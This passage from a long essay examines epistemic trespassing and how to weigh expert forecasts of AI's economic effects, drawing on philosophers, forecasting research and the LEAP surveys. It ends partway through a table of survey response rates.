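A third defence, which he expects to be among the most common, is that the trespasser's skills carry over, and sometimes they do. In a 1941 experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. But skills become less useful the further people move from where they learned them, and people may also use them where they don't apply. In one study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked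 how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. One child who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in such problems. An AI specialist who forecasts job losses directly from rising test scores may be making a similar mistake.

A specialist's skills can carry over to a new field without any evidence that they have. Ballantyne would therefore want to see a record of good judgments in the new field, just as a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should be ready to play some. Economists would also struggle to meet this standard, because nobody has a record of forecasting economies in which machines can do most work.

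Specialists who trespass on another field rarely notice that they need to justify doing so. Ballantyne explains this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, which the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999. People often need the same knowledge to recognise a correct answer as to give one. Someone who has never read that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors may see no reason to suspect that their own forecast of AI adoption is too fast. Kruger and Dunning tested students on subjects such as grammar and logic, not professionals outside their specialism, and psychologists still dispute how much of the effect is a statistical artefact. But if the explanation is even partly right, an organiser can't find trespassers by asking people whether they know enough about the subject.

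For specialists who notice that they are outside their field, Ballantyne recommends learning the other field or giving up confident answers to the hybrid question. Alfred Mele, a philosopher who heard neuroscientists claim that free will was an illusion, learned enough of the science to judge the claim himself. A specialist can also limit herself to a conditional claim, such as "if AI can do most office work by 2035, wages will fall", and leave others to judge whether the condition will be met. Or she can ask a colleague from the other field to comment on her answer, though she may not be able to tell whether that colleague's views are typical. For example, an AI specialist with a forecast of 18% growth would hear very different comments from Korinek than from Acemoglu.

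### Who decides where a field ends?

Some philosophers think that Ballantyne makes fields sound more separate than they are. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone-marrow transplant, but the haematologist in charge of the patient rejects the advice because the patient can't absorb enough food to recover from one. She has overruled a cancer specialist on cancer treatment, but she knows enough about medicine in general, and more than the specialist about this patient, to do so. Her decision fits none of the three defences, because she doesn't think that cancer medicine is useless, that blood tests have settled the matter, or that she has a cancer specialist's skills. On this view, a specialist's authority extends into a neighbouring field as far as the two fields share knowledge and problems, and specialists in those fields should welcome each other instead of treating each other as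 intruders.

This better describes the people who forecast AI's effects, many of whom work near the border between fields. A labour economist who has studied how offices adopted computers can reasonably challenge an AI specialist's claim that firms will replace their clerks within two years of a new model's release. The same economist is much less qualified to judge whether larger models will keep improving. Both sides agree that doubts should grow as specialists move further from their own field, so the practical disagreement with Ballantyne is mostly over who has to justify such a move.

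In his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith makes a more radical objection by asking who has the right to call someone a trespasser. In practice, experts decide who else counts as an expert, and a group can do this for years without having the expertise it claims, which Smith calls squatting. His examples include the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, whose members won Nobel Prizes although, he says, their models bore little resemblance to reality. Chemists can prove their competence by making things happen with chemicals, but in fields without such a test, agreement among insiders is weaker evidence of expertise.

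Smith also complains that Ballantyne considers the harms of trespassing but ignores the benefits. Outsiders can force insiders to improve, as he thinks Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics into election forecasting. They also feel less pressure to conform. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against official advice, and health authorities later adopted her view. And outsiders have unusual ideas. In a study Smith cites, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough to wear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the others' fields than for its own.

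A novel idea can still be wrong, so the last benefit helps more with finding what a forecast leaves out than with estimating how large the missing effect is. The critics who pointed out that Acemoglu's formula omits AI's effect on research were useful in this way, whatever their own competence in economics. Some of Smith's examples also fit Ballantyne's advice better than Smith suggests. Silver built his own models and tested them against election results. John von Neumann, a mathematician Smith mentions for his work in economics, wrote his main book on the subject with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

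But Smith's challenge is especially strong here, because economists earned their authority on growth and jobs by studying technologies that left people with plenty to do. The two professions disagree partly about whether that authority extends to a technology that might not.

### Does it help to warn the audience?

Joshua DiPaolo, in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority over people who can't check the expert's claims. This explains why it does harm even when the trespasser hasn't noticed. It also suggests a remedy. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that when experts speak outside their field and listeners could easily mistake them for experts on the subject, they should make clear that they are not speaking as experts. In one of his examples, a meteorologist on local television answers a question about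 marine life. She could begin by saying that the question is outside her expertise.

Scientists seem to want colleagues to say when they are speaking outside their field, but find this hard to do. In *Advocacy*, an interview study with 47 climate scientists, one complained of colleagues who "fluidly move across boundaries" without declaring where their expertise ends. But interviewees had trouble defining an area of expertise in practice. A doctorate shows that someone is a scientist more clearly than it shows which scientific fields they are expert in.

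Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that Gerken's rule is not enough in court, and that expert witnesses should not give expert opinions outside their field at all. The rule could mean that a warning makes such a statement acceptable, or only that it reduces the harm of a statement the speaker should not have made. Satta argues that neither is adequate in a trial, because jurors sit through hours of testimony and will remember that the court presented someone as an expert long after they have forgotten a brief disclaimer. And since the rules allow only qualified experts to give such opinions, jurors can reasonably take the judge's silence as a sign that the witness is qualified.

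His main example is Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat at a guard in 1988. A jury convicted him of attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death. HIV doesn't spread through saliva, but a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had read about AIDS on her own both testified for the prosecution that it could. Another prosecution witness, an infectious-disease doctor, called the risk low but not zero. The defence's only expert, a professor who ran a research programme on HIV, said that nobody had ever shown transmission through saliva. Three higher courts let the conviction stand.

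Most forecasts reach the public in ways that resemble Gerken's television interview, and his rule suits them well. A survey is more like Satta's courtroom, because the organiser chooses respondents for their expertise and readers assume that the organiser chose well. If an AI specialist writes "I know nothing about wages" beside her wage forecast, averaging her number with the rest removes the warning. Organisers should therefore leave her out of the average for that question or report each group of specialists separately.

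### Hinton on radiologists, Krugman on the internet

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The profession grew instead. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

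Hinton had made two forecasts. The first, that software would learn to read scans, was within his own field, and he saw earlier than most people how good it would become. The second, that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, involved a hybrid question. The answer depended on how much of a radiologist's day goes into reading images, whether cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans, and how soon regulators and insurers would accept readings by software alone. Hinton lacked the evidence on these points, and his work on neural networks would not have supplied it.

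Hinton's advice was also more dangerous than the forecast behind it. An American who starts medical school needs about nine years to become a radiologist. If schools had followed the advice in 2016, the shortage would have begun in about 2025, and no one could have corrected it quickly. Hinton later defended himself by claiming only that he was right about the direction. That defence has the weakness Kling complained of in 2009, because it sets no date by which he could be proved wrong.

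Economists make the opposite mistake. In a 1998 article for the magazine *Red Herring*, Paul Krugman predicted that the growth of the internet would slow drastically. By 2005 or so, he wrote, it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. He thought enthusiasts overrated the value of connecting people because "most people have nothing to say to each other". The internet kept growing, and about a billion people were online by 2005.

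Krugman's article was titled *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, and he later said he had meant to be provocative. He started from an economist's question, what a network is worth to its users, but answered it with a guess about what people would do with a technology that was still changing. Smith credits Krugman with exposing the freshwater school, so a person can be a valuable critic of a neighbouring field and still be a poor guide to a more distant one.

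### Is "ask an economist" advice about economics?

In April 2026, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said people should ask economists about AI and jobs, and ignore Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun himself on the subject.

This looks like the modesty that Ballantyne recommends. LeCun declined to answer a question outside his field, told the public who could answer it, and included himself among the people to ignore. Amodei's forecast of very high unemployment needs an economist's scrutiny because it depends on how quickly firms dismiss people and how quickly those people find other work. Experience of building language models is little help in predicting either.

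But economists know about jobs mostly from studying earlier technologies, which took over some tasks and left the rest to people. That evidence is a good guide if AI does the same, and a much poorer one if machines come to do nearly everything people can. Someone who refers the public to economists to settle the matter is assuming that AI will be enough like earlier technologies for the economists' evidence to apply, which is a judgment about what AI will be able to do. LeCun is well qualified to make that judgment, and he has long doubted that language models will reach human-level intelligence. Hinton and Bengio are equally well qualified and much more worried about how capable AI will become.

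A more generous reading is that LeCun assumed nothing about AI's capabilities and meant only that economists are better at working out the consequences of whatever happens. On that reading he is right, but his advice is incomplete. Economists' forecasts can be as far apart as Acemoglu's and Korinek's, and much of that gap comes from what they assume about AI. To judge those assumptions, the public would still need to consult the people LeCun told them to ignore.

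### Competence and interest are separate problems

Amodei also runs a company that sells AI. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution separate from trespassing, because it affects what people say inside their own field too. He is an expert on what AI models can do, and he gains if customers and investors believe they can do a great deal. A reader who ignores his unemployment forecast because it is outside his field, but accepts his forecast of capability, still hasn't accounted for the conflict of interest.

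Korinek's position in July 2026 was almost the reverse. He was on leave at Anthropic when he helped to organise the economists' joint warning, but he was speaking about his own subject, so it would be a mistake to call him a trespasser. A reader could still reasonably compare his forecasts with those of economists who have no connection to the company.

Incompetence can produce errors in any direction, and a colleague from the right field can often correct them. Errors from self-interest tend to favour one side, and more knowledge may only make them more persuasive. Incompetence and self-interest can also occur together. Satta notes that the parties to an American trial pay their own expert witnesses, who may be tempted to go beyond their field to say what the paying side wants. According to Ballantyne, vitamin C manufacturers paid for Pauling's public campaign and made fortunes from the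 sales.

It is often hard to tell which way an interest biases a forecast. A chief executive who predicts mass unemployment advertises the power of his product, but he also invites regulators to restrict it. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that is developing a different kind of AI, so he benefits if people lose faith in language models. Acemoglu has a well-known estimate to defend, and he restated it in a magazine published by Microsoft AI, though Microsoft would presumably prefer a higher estimate.

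The philosopher Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), argues that laypeople can't reliably weigh experts' competing interests. Climate sceptics may have industry money, but climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige, and it takes expertise to know which interests distort research more. Tobacco companies even funded sound research into real but rare causes of lung cancer, which helped them by drawing attention away from smoking. This is a good argument against dismissing people because of who pays them, but readers can still check whether people with different interests reach similar conclusions.

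### Signs to look for in a text

Levy's doubts apply to any list of signs. He argues that a layperson who decides which experts are trespassing has to judge where fields end and which skills carry over. Those judgments take expertise, so laypeople who make them are doing much the same thing as trespassers. He thinks credentials and agreement among experts mainly help people extend their trust in institutions to new claims, and don't help those who trust the wrong institutions.

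Satta is more hopeful and thinks judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise moderate and severe trespassing from a witness's credentials and past work. The Weeks trial supports both views. Anyone could have noticed that a psychologist was testifying about a virus, but the jury convicted anyway. The infectious-disease doctor's weakness was much harder to see, because he had the right general training but had apparently done no research on HIV.

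Levy is probably right that a checklist can't tell a reader which of two well-qualified specialists to believe. Finding the sentence where an author leaves his own field is an easier task, and a reader who finds it knows what to ask a specialist in the other field. Several things in a text can help:

- The author answers a question from another field without citing anyone in it. In Hinton's case this was the step from reading scans to training radiologists. Where there is a citation, the reader should check that the study measured the right thing. Acemoglu did cite research on AI for his 23%, but it was about computer vision.
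- The author is more certain than the specialists are. AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement, so an economist who assumes a single date for it, with no range, is claiming to know more about AI than they do.
- A conditional claim has lost its "if". "Wages will fall if machines can do all work" is within an economist's competence. When the same author later writes only that wages will fall, she has added a forecast about machines.
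- The author dismisses the other field in a sentence or two. There may be good reasons to ignore it, but someone who has them can usually describe the field's best argument and say what is wrong with it.
- Nobody from the other field appears among the co-authors or in the acknowledgements. This is weak evidence, since people can learn a second field, and a single friendly colleague may not be typical of hers.
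- Everyone who supports the claim relies on the same source. Levy thinks that outsiders can rarely judge whether experts agree independently, but a methods section sometimes makes it plain, as with the European estimates that borrow Acemoglu's method.

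## Testing how much weight a person's judgment deserves

An organiser who leaves AI specialists out of the average forecast on wages may still have a dozen economists to choose between. Acemoglu and Korinek are both working in their own field, but their growth forecasts differ by a factor of about 250. The organiser therefore needs evidence about each person as well as their field. Some of it, such as a job title, takes a minute to look up. The most reliable evidence is a record of past forecasts, which can take years to collect.

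### What an outsider can judge

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, the experts' credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their past record.

Arguments are easy to find, but a novice usually can't check their premises. Someone who has never studied economics can't tell whether Hulten's theorem applies to AI. But he can notice that one expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign that she knows more. Quick and confident replies are much weaker evidence, because people can learn to sound well informed, as coached witnesses do.

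Counting the experts on each side is also cheap, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it misleads. Suppose a novice thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will add more than a percentage point a year to growth. Call this claim H. He learns that an economist, X, believes H, and he thinks X would be twice as likely to believe it if it were true as if it were false. His odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. Then he learns that another economist, Y, also believes H. This should raise his confidence further only if

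P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

where the vertical bar means "given that". If Y is as reliable as X and worked from separate evidence, the odds double again to 4:1, or 80%. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the novice should stay at 67%, even if fifty more economists do the same. Y doesn't have to be a devoted follower for this to happen. An economist who agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, adds nothing either. The European estimates that apply Acemoglu's method are somewhere in between, because their authors used different data but would share any flaw in the method.

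Evidence about a person's interests takes a little longer to find. Goldman cites work by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. A reader who knows who paid for a study therefore knows which direction of bias to suspect. But it's unclear how much of the gap comes from bias, since companies may also choose to study their more promising drugs.

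Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that a novice can check an expert's answers to questions he couldn't have answered himself, because questions can become easier with time. Very few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Similarly, a novice can't forecast US growth in 2027, but in 2028 he can look it up and see which economists came close.

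Judging experts by their track records is difficult because those records are scarce. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right. Goldman suggests that a few experts with proven records could vouch for others, which would provide evidence about many more people. This works only if experts can tell which of their colleagues are accurate.

### Can experts tell who is accurate?

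Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and plant health. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, the participants briefly described their training and experience to one another. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone present, including themselves, would do on test questions about their field. The organisers drew the questions from sources such as unpublished experiments. Participants answered between five and ten questions, discussed their answers, and then answered again.

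Workshop participants largely agreed about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Colleagues also gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that more highly rated people tended to make smaller errors. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

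Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them. Their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion, that reputation is a poor guide but not necessarily a useless one. In a group of 13 to 25 people, a correlation has to be about 0.4 to 0.55 to be statistically significant, so each workshop could easily have missed a moderate one. After the discussion, five of the six correlations between reputation and error were negative, meaning that people with better reputations tended to make smaller errors. The average was about −0.2, and at that strength reputation would account for about 4% of the variation in people's errors. The true figure could be higher, because five to ten questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, which makes any real relation look weaker.

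Some experience in a field may matter more than prestige in it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 people who made estimates about natural resources, found no clear differences in accuracy by title, age or employer. But the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

Academic success was also a poor guide to accuracy when the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict the results of an experiment, described in *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?* (2018). Online workers were paid to press two keys in turn for ten minutes. Some earned money for each batch of presses, while others earned money for charity or received only encouragement. The academics predicted how hard people would work under 15 such arrangements. Those with more citations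 or a higher rank were no more accurate, and neither were those who specialised in the relevant field or had used online workers themselves. As a group, the academics came closer to the right numbers than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the arrangements from most to least effective. People who predicted one result well were somewhat more likely to predict others well.

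Credentials can therefore help an organiser decide whom to invite, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a full professor's growth forecast should count for twice as much as a junior colleague's.

### Tetlock's specialists, inside and outside their speciality

Burgman's participants estimated facts, but forecasters have to judge events that have not happened yet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts for about twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he and his co-authors put the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Tim Mack says the experts averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialities, and gives a total of 82,361 probability estimates. The two counts are probably compatible. Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock for *Wired*,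 notes that most questions had three possible answers, so a single prediction would usually have contained three probabilities.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't. He also compared experts' forecasts inside their speciality with their forecasts outside it. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the outsiders, whom he called dilettantes, were no less accurate. Specialists may even have overestimated the chances of rare events by more than the dilettantes did, according to a summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, an investment-research firm.

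This is weaker evidence than it seems against Ballantyne's view that people judge less reliably outside their field. Tetlock's dilettantes were experienced professionals, and both they and the specialists did better than university students. Some knowledge helped, but additional knowledge soon stopped helping. *Everybody's an Expert*, Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review of the book, quotes Tetlock's remark that the predictive returns to knowledge diminish "disconcertingly quickly". A political scientist who forecasts events in an unfamiliar country is also much closer to their own field than an AI engineer who forecasts wages. An AI engineer who has read widely in economics might still forecast growth in 2035 about as well as an economist, partly because the economist's specialised knowledge helps little so far ahead.

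The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought. According to a web summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock described the difference with two terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and are readier to change their minds. Foxes did better on both of Tetlock's measures. An organiser can get a rough idea of someone's thinking style from a few articles or interviews, but shouldn't simply invite the people who appear on television most often, because Tetlock found that experts in demand were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues.

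Choosing foxes could be a mistake when forecasting transformative technology. Tetlock's forecasters generally overestimated the probability of change, so his scores rewarded people who expected little to happen. Expecting little is usually a good habit, but it would fail badly in the decade when machines learned to do most work. A hedgehog whose one big idea was AI might be the only person to foresee this, but hedgehogs with other big ideas would have been just as confident.

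### Has the person had a chance to learn?

An organiser can also ask whether anyone in an expert's position could have learned to make the judgment well. Daniel Kahneman had documented the errors of expert intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to debate their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that experts develop trustworthy intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and they have had enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

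Nurses in one intensive-care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Traders who pick individual stocks don't meet the first condition, because any reliable public clue about a company would already have affected its share price.

An expert can meet both conditions for one question and fail them for another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. AI specialists and economists also have fractionated expertise.

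| Who is judging what | Is it regular enough to learn? | How soon does the answer come? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI specialist predicting how next year's models will do on tests | Fairly, because scores have tended to follow trends | Within months |
| An economist predicting growth over the next year | In ordinary years, but much less so before a recession | Soon after each quarter, with later revisions |
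| Either of them predicting an economy in which machines do most work | Nobody knows, because there has never been one | Perhaps not for decades |

An AI specialist's forecast of next year's test scores deserves more trust than their forecast of when machines will be able to run a company, even though both questions are about capability. People learn less from feedback when they never write their predictions down, because they can misremember having expected whatever happened.

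Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A manager who stops hiring clerks because he expects AI to replace them could make a similar mistake. A year later he will have fewer clerks, and may take this as proof that he was right about AI.

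Kahneman and Klein think Tetlock's experts failed because forecasting distant political events is impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived female. They may be right about distant events, but people can forecast near ones quite well. Moore and colleagues analysed a tournament in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events over three years. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and trained forecasters working in teams by about 1. Whether an environment is regular enough for people to forecast well therefore depends on how far ahead they are looking.

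Checking the two conditions takes an hour's thought and no cooperation from the expert, but it shows only whether the expert could have learned good judgment, not whether they did. Baseball scouts see plenty of players and find out how they turn out, yet many kept being impressed by a player's looks. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and economists can fairly reply that their arithmetic relies on models instead. But Acemoglu's assumption that firms will automate about a quarter of the work AI can do is a judgment, and he has never seen how such an estimate turned out.

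### Testing conversation and consistency

Some tests need the expert's cooperation but can be used before any of the expert's forecasts have come true. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), distinguish people who can contribute to a field from people who can only converse in it. They call the ability to converse "interactional expertise", which people acquire by talking with specialists over a long time. An economist who has worked beside AI researchers for several years may be unable to train a model but still understand why a colleague thinks a test result is misleading.

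Collins and Evans test this ability with an imitation game. A judge from the field sends written questions to two people he can't see, one from the field and one pretending to be, and tries to tell which is which. Collins tried it himself after studying gravitational-wave physicists for decades. He and a physicist answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

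Someone who passes is a good choice to write the definitions both groups will use, or to interview specialists about their reasons. The game takes a few hours and needs a willing judge and a genuine specialist. The game doesn't test accuracy, though. If most AI researchers are too optimistic about robots, an economist who talks just like them will probably be too optimistic as well.

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a test for fields in which nobody knows the right answers. They argued that a good judge should at least give different answers to different cases and similar answers when the same case comes up again. Their measure is

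discrimination ÷ inconsistency

where discrimination is how much a person's answers vary between cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the person judges the same case twice. A higher ratio is better.

Suppose an organiser asks two economists what share of firms will use AI for each of three tasks by 2030, and asks again a month later without showing them their earlier answers.

| Task | Economist A, first and second answer | Economist B, first and second answer |
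|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 70%, 60% | 70%, 30% |
| Reading contracts | 40%, 50% | 40%, 60% |
| Choosing whom to hire | 10%, 20% | 10%, 50% |

A simple way to calculate the ratio is to average each person's two answers for each task, take the variance of those three averages, and divide it by the average variance within the pairs of answers. This gives 633 ÷ 50, or about 13, for Economist A and 133 ÷ 600, or about 0.2, for Economist B. Their first answers were identical, so anyone who surveyed them only once would have treated the two as equally good.

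The organiser has good reason to give Economist B's numbers little weight, but a high ratio doesn't show that Economist A is right. Someone who ranked tasks by the length of their names would be consistent and would tell different tasks apart, so the test can only expose bad judges. It also works less well if people remember what they said the month before.

### Seed questions

A seed question is one whose answer the organiser knows or will soon know, but which the respondent can't look up. AI specialists could predict a test result that a laboratory has measured but not yet published, and economists could predict next month's unemployment rate or the outcome of an unpublished trial of AI in a call centre. Burgman and colleagues recommend choosing questions as similar as possible to those in the real forecast. Only one of the 124 people at their workshops refused to let them use the answers,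 which may reassure organisers who worry that distinguished people will refuse to take a test.

Suppose an AI specialist and an economist each answer ten yes-or-no questions about AI and ten about the economy, and say how likely each answer is to be right. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person states the same probability for all ten answers in a field.

| | Ten questions about AI | Ten questions about the economy |
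|---|---|---|
| AI specialist | Says 80%, gets 8 right, Brier score 0.16 | Says 80%, gets 5 right, Brier score 0.34 |
| Economist | Says 60%, gets 6 right, Brier score 0.24 | Says 80%, gets 7 right, Brier score 0.22 |

For a forecast of 80%, a right answer adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and a wrong one adds 0.8², or 0.64. The AI specialist's score on AI is therefore (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. On the economy she also said 80% but got only half the answers right. She would have scored better by saying 50% every time, which gives 0.25. The economist got only six answers right on AI, but he said 60%, which matched his accuracy.

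The difference between 0.34 and 0.22 is too small to show that the economist is the better judge of the economy. At 80% confidence, each answer that changes from right to wrong raises the score by 0.06, so the difference comes from just two questions. Two people who each have a 60% chance of getting any question right will have totals out of ten that differ by two or more about half the time. To have a good chance of telling someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is right 50% of the time, an organiser would need to ask each of them about 90 questions. Telling 70% from 60% would take about 350, roughly as many as were asked in three years of the tournament that Moore and colleagues studied.

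Ten questions are more useful for detecting serious overconfidence. If the AI specialist really had an 80% chance of being right on each economic question, she would get five or fewer right only about 3% of the time. After a score that low, the organiser can reasonably doubt her confidence about the economy, even without knowing whether she is a worse judge of it than her colleague. Both calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. If six of the ten AI questions depend on how well one new model performs, those six provide little more evidence than one question would.

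Questions that resolve within months are also an imperfect test of judgment about 2035. According to CXO Advisory's summary, Tetlock found that people who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones and on questions outside their speciality. That is encouraging, but his questions were about politics and ordinary economic change. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts of very advanced AI have resolved to check anyone's calibration. For now, an organiser could use seed scores to weight some people more than others, but only with large samples and without much confidence that the weights will hold for the distant future.

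### How LEAP's forecasts of AI have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute is building a record of this kind with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed regularly since June 2025. In the first surveys, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. Many of the experts were therefore not AI specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

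One of the early questions was about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate it, or solve almost all of it, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and Epoch declared that tier saturated. This may not formally settle the panel's question, and Epoch had replaced the problems with a corrected set in June. But most of the experts seem to have been too cautious by at least four years. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in a 2022 tournament.

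But early results exaggerate this kind of error. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 milestones a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and is perfectly calibrated, so 30 of them happen. In 2026, the only milestones that can be scored are those AI has already reached, and the panel gave each of them just 30%. The 70 that won't happen by 2030 can't count in the panel's favour until the deadline. Questions with early deadlines are fairer because both successes and failures can be counted once the deadline passes.

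Not every LEAP question can help identify good judges of AI. One asks panellists to predict what share of the panel will say, in December 2030, that the world is closest to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. A panellist could score well on this question by knowing her colleagues' opinions, even if those opinions were wrong.

LEAP's early results also can't show whether economists or AI specialists deserve more weight, because groups that make nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same scores. When the institute compared its groups of experts in pairs, their forecasts differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not far above the about 20 expected by chance.

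An error about mathematics tests also does not show that the panel is wrong about jobs. Hinton was right that software would learn to read scans, but his forecast for radiologists failed. The median LEAP expert expected American white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued, and nobody can score that forecast for another four years.

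## Asking economists and AI specialists about separate parts

An organiser has to decide what to ask each respondent. The simplest plan is to ask everyone every question, as the economist William Nordhaus did for climate change in 1994. He had economists and natural scientists estimate how much damage warming would do to the economy, and the scientists expected far more damage than the economists did. Robert Pindyck, another economist, later also surveyed both groups.

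A gap like this is hard to interpret. The scientists may have known about kinds of damage the economists had never considered, or they may have underrated how well farmers and firms adapt, which economists study. Averaging the two groups' estimates gives a number in between but doesn't correct either mistake.

An organiser learns more by asking forecasters about each part of the question separately. Everyone first estimates the probability of each path the technology could take, and then says what would happen to the economy on that path.

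| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth with rapid progress | Growth without it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 4% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Ben | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Carla | 20% | 7% | 2% | 3.0% |
| David | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |

Anna and Ben disagree only about AI, so an AI specialist might be able to settle their argument. Carla and David agree about AI but disagree about the economy. A survey of overall forecasts alone would show the same 0.8-point gap within each pair, but not the reason for it.

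### Three scenarios and four groups

The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which it published in March 2026. Ezra Karger and Otto Kuusela led the work, and their co-authors include Bryan and Tetlock. Respondents divided 100% between three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
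- **Moderate progress.** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, and can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract for it.

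Respondents also forecast growth, employment, inequality and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally and under each scenario. For the most important outcomes, they added 10th and 90th percentile estimates, which they could give only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid-progress scenario. The survey took about eight hours.

Economists therefore still answered questions about AI, and AI specialists answered questions about wages. But because the institute recorded the answers separately, a reader can take the scenario probabilities from one group and the economic effects from another.

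### Who answered, and who did not

| Group | Invited | Completed the survey | Kept in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4,866 | 147 (3%) | 121 |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 (70%) | 38 |
| General public | 1,395 | 401 (29%) | 401 |

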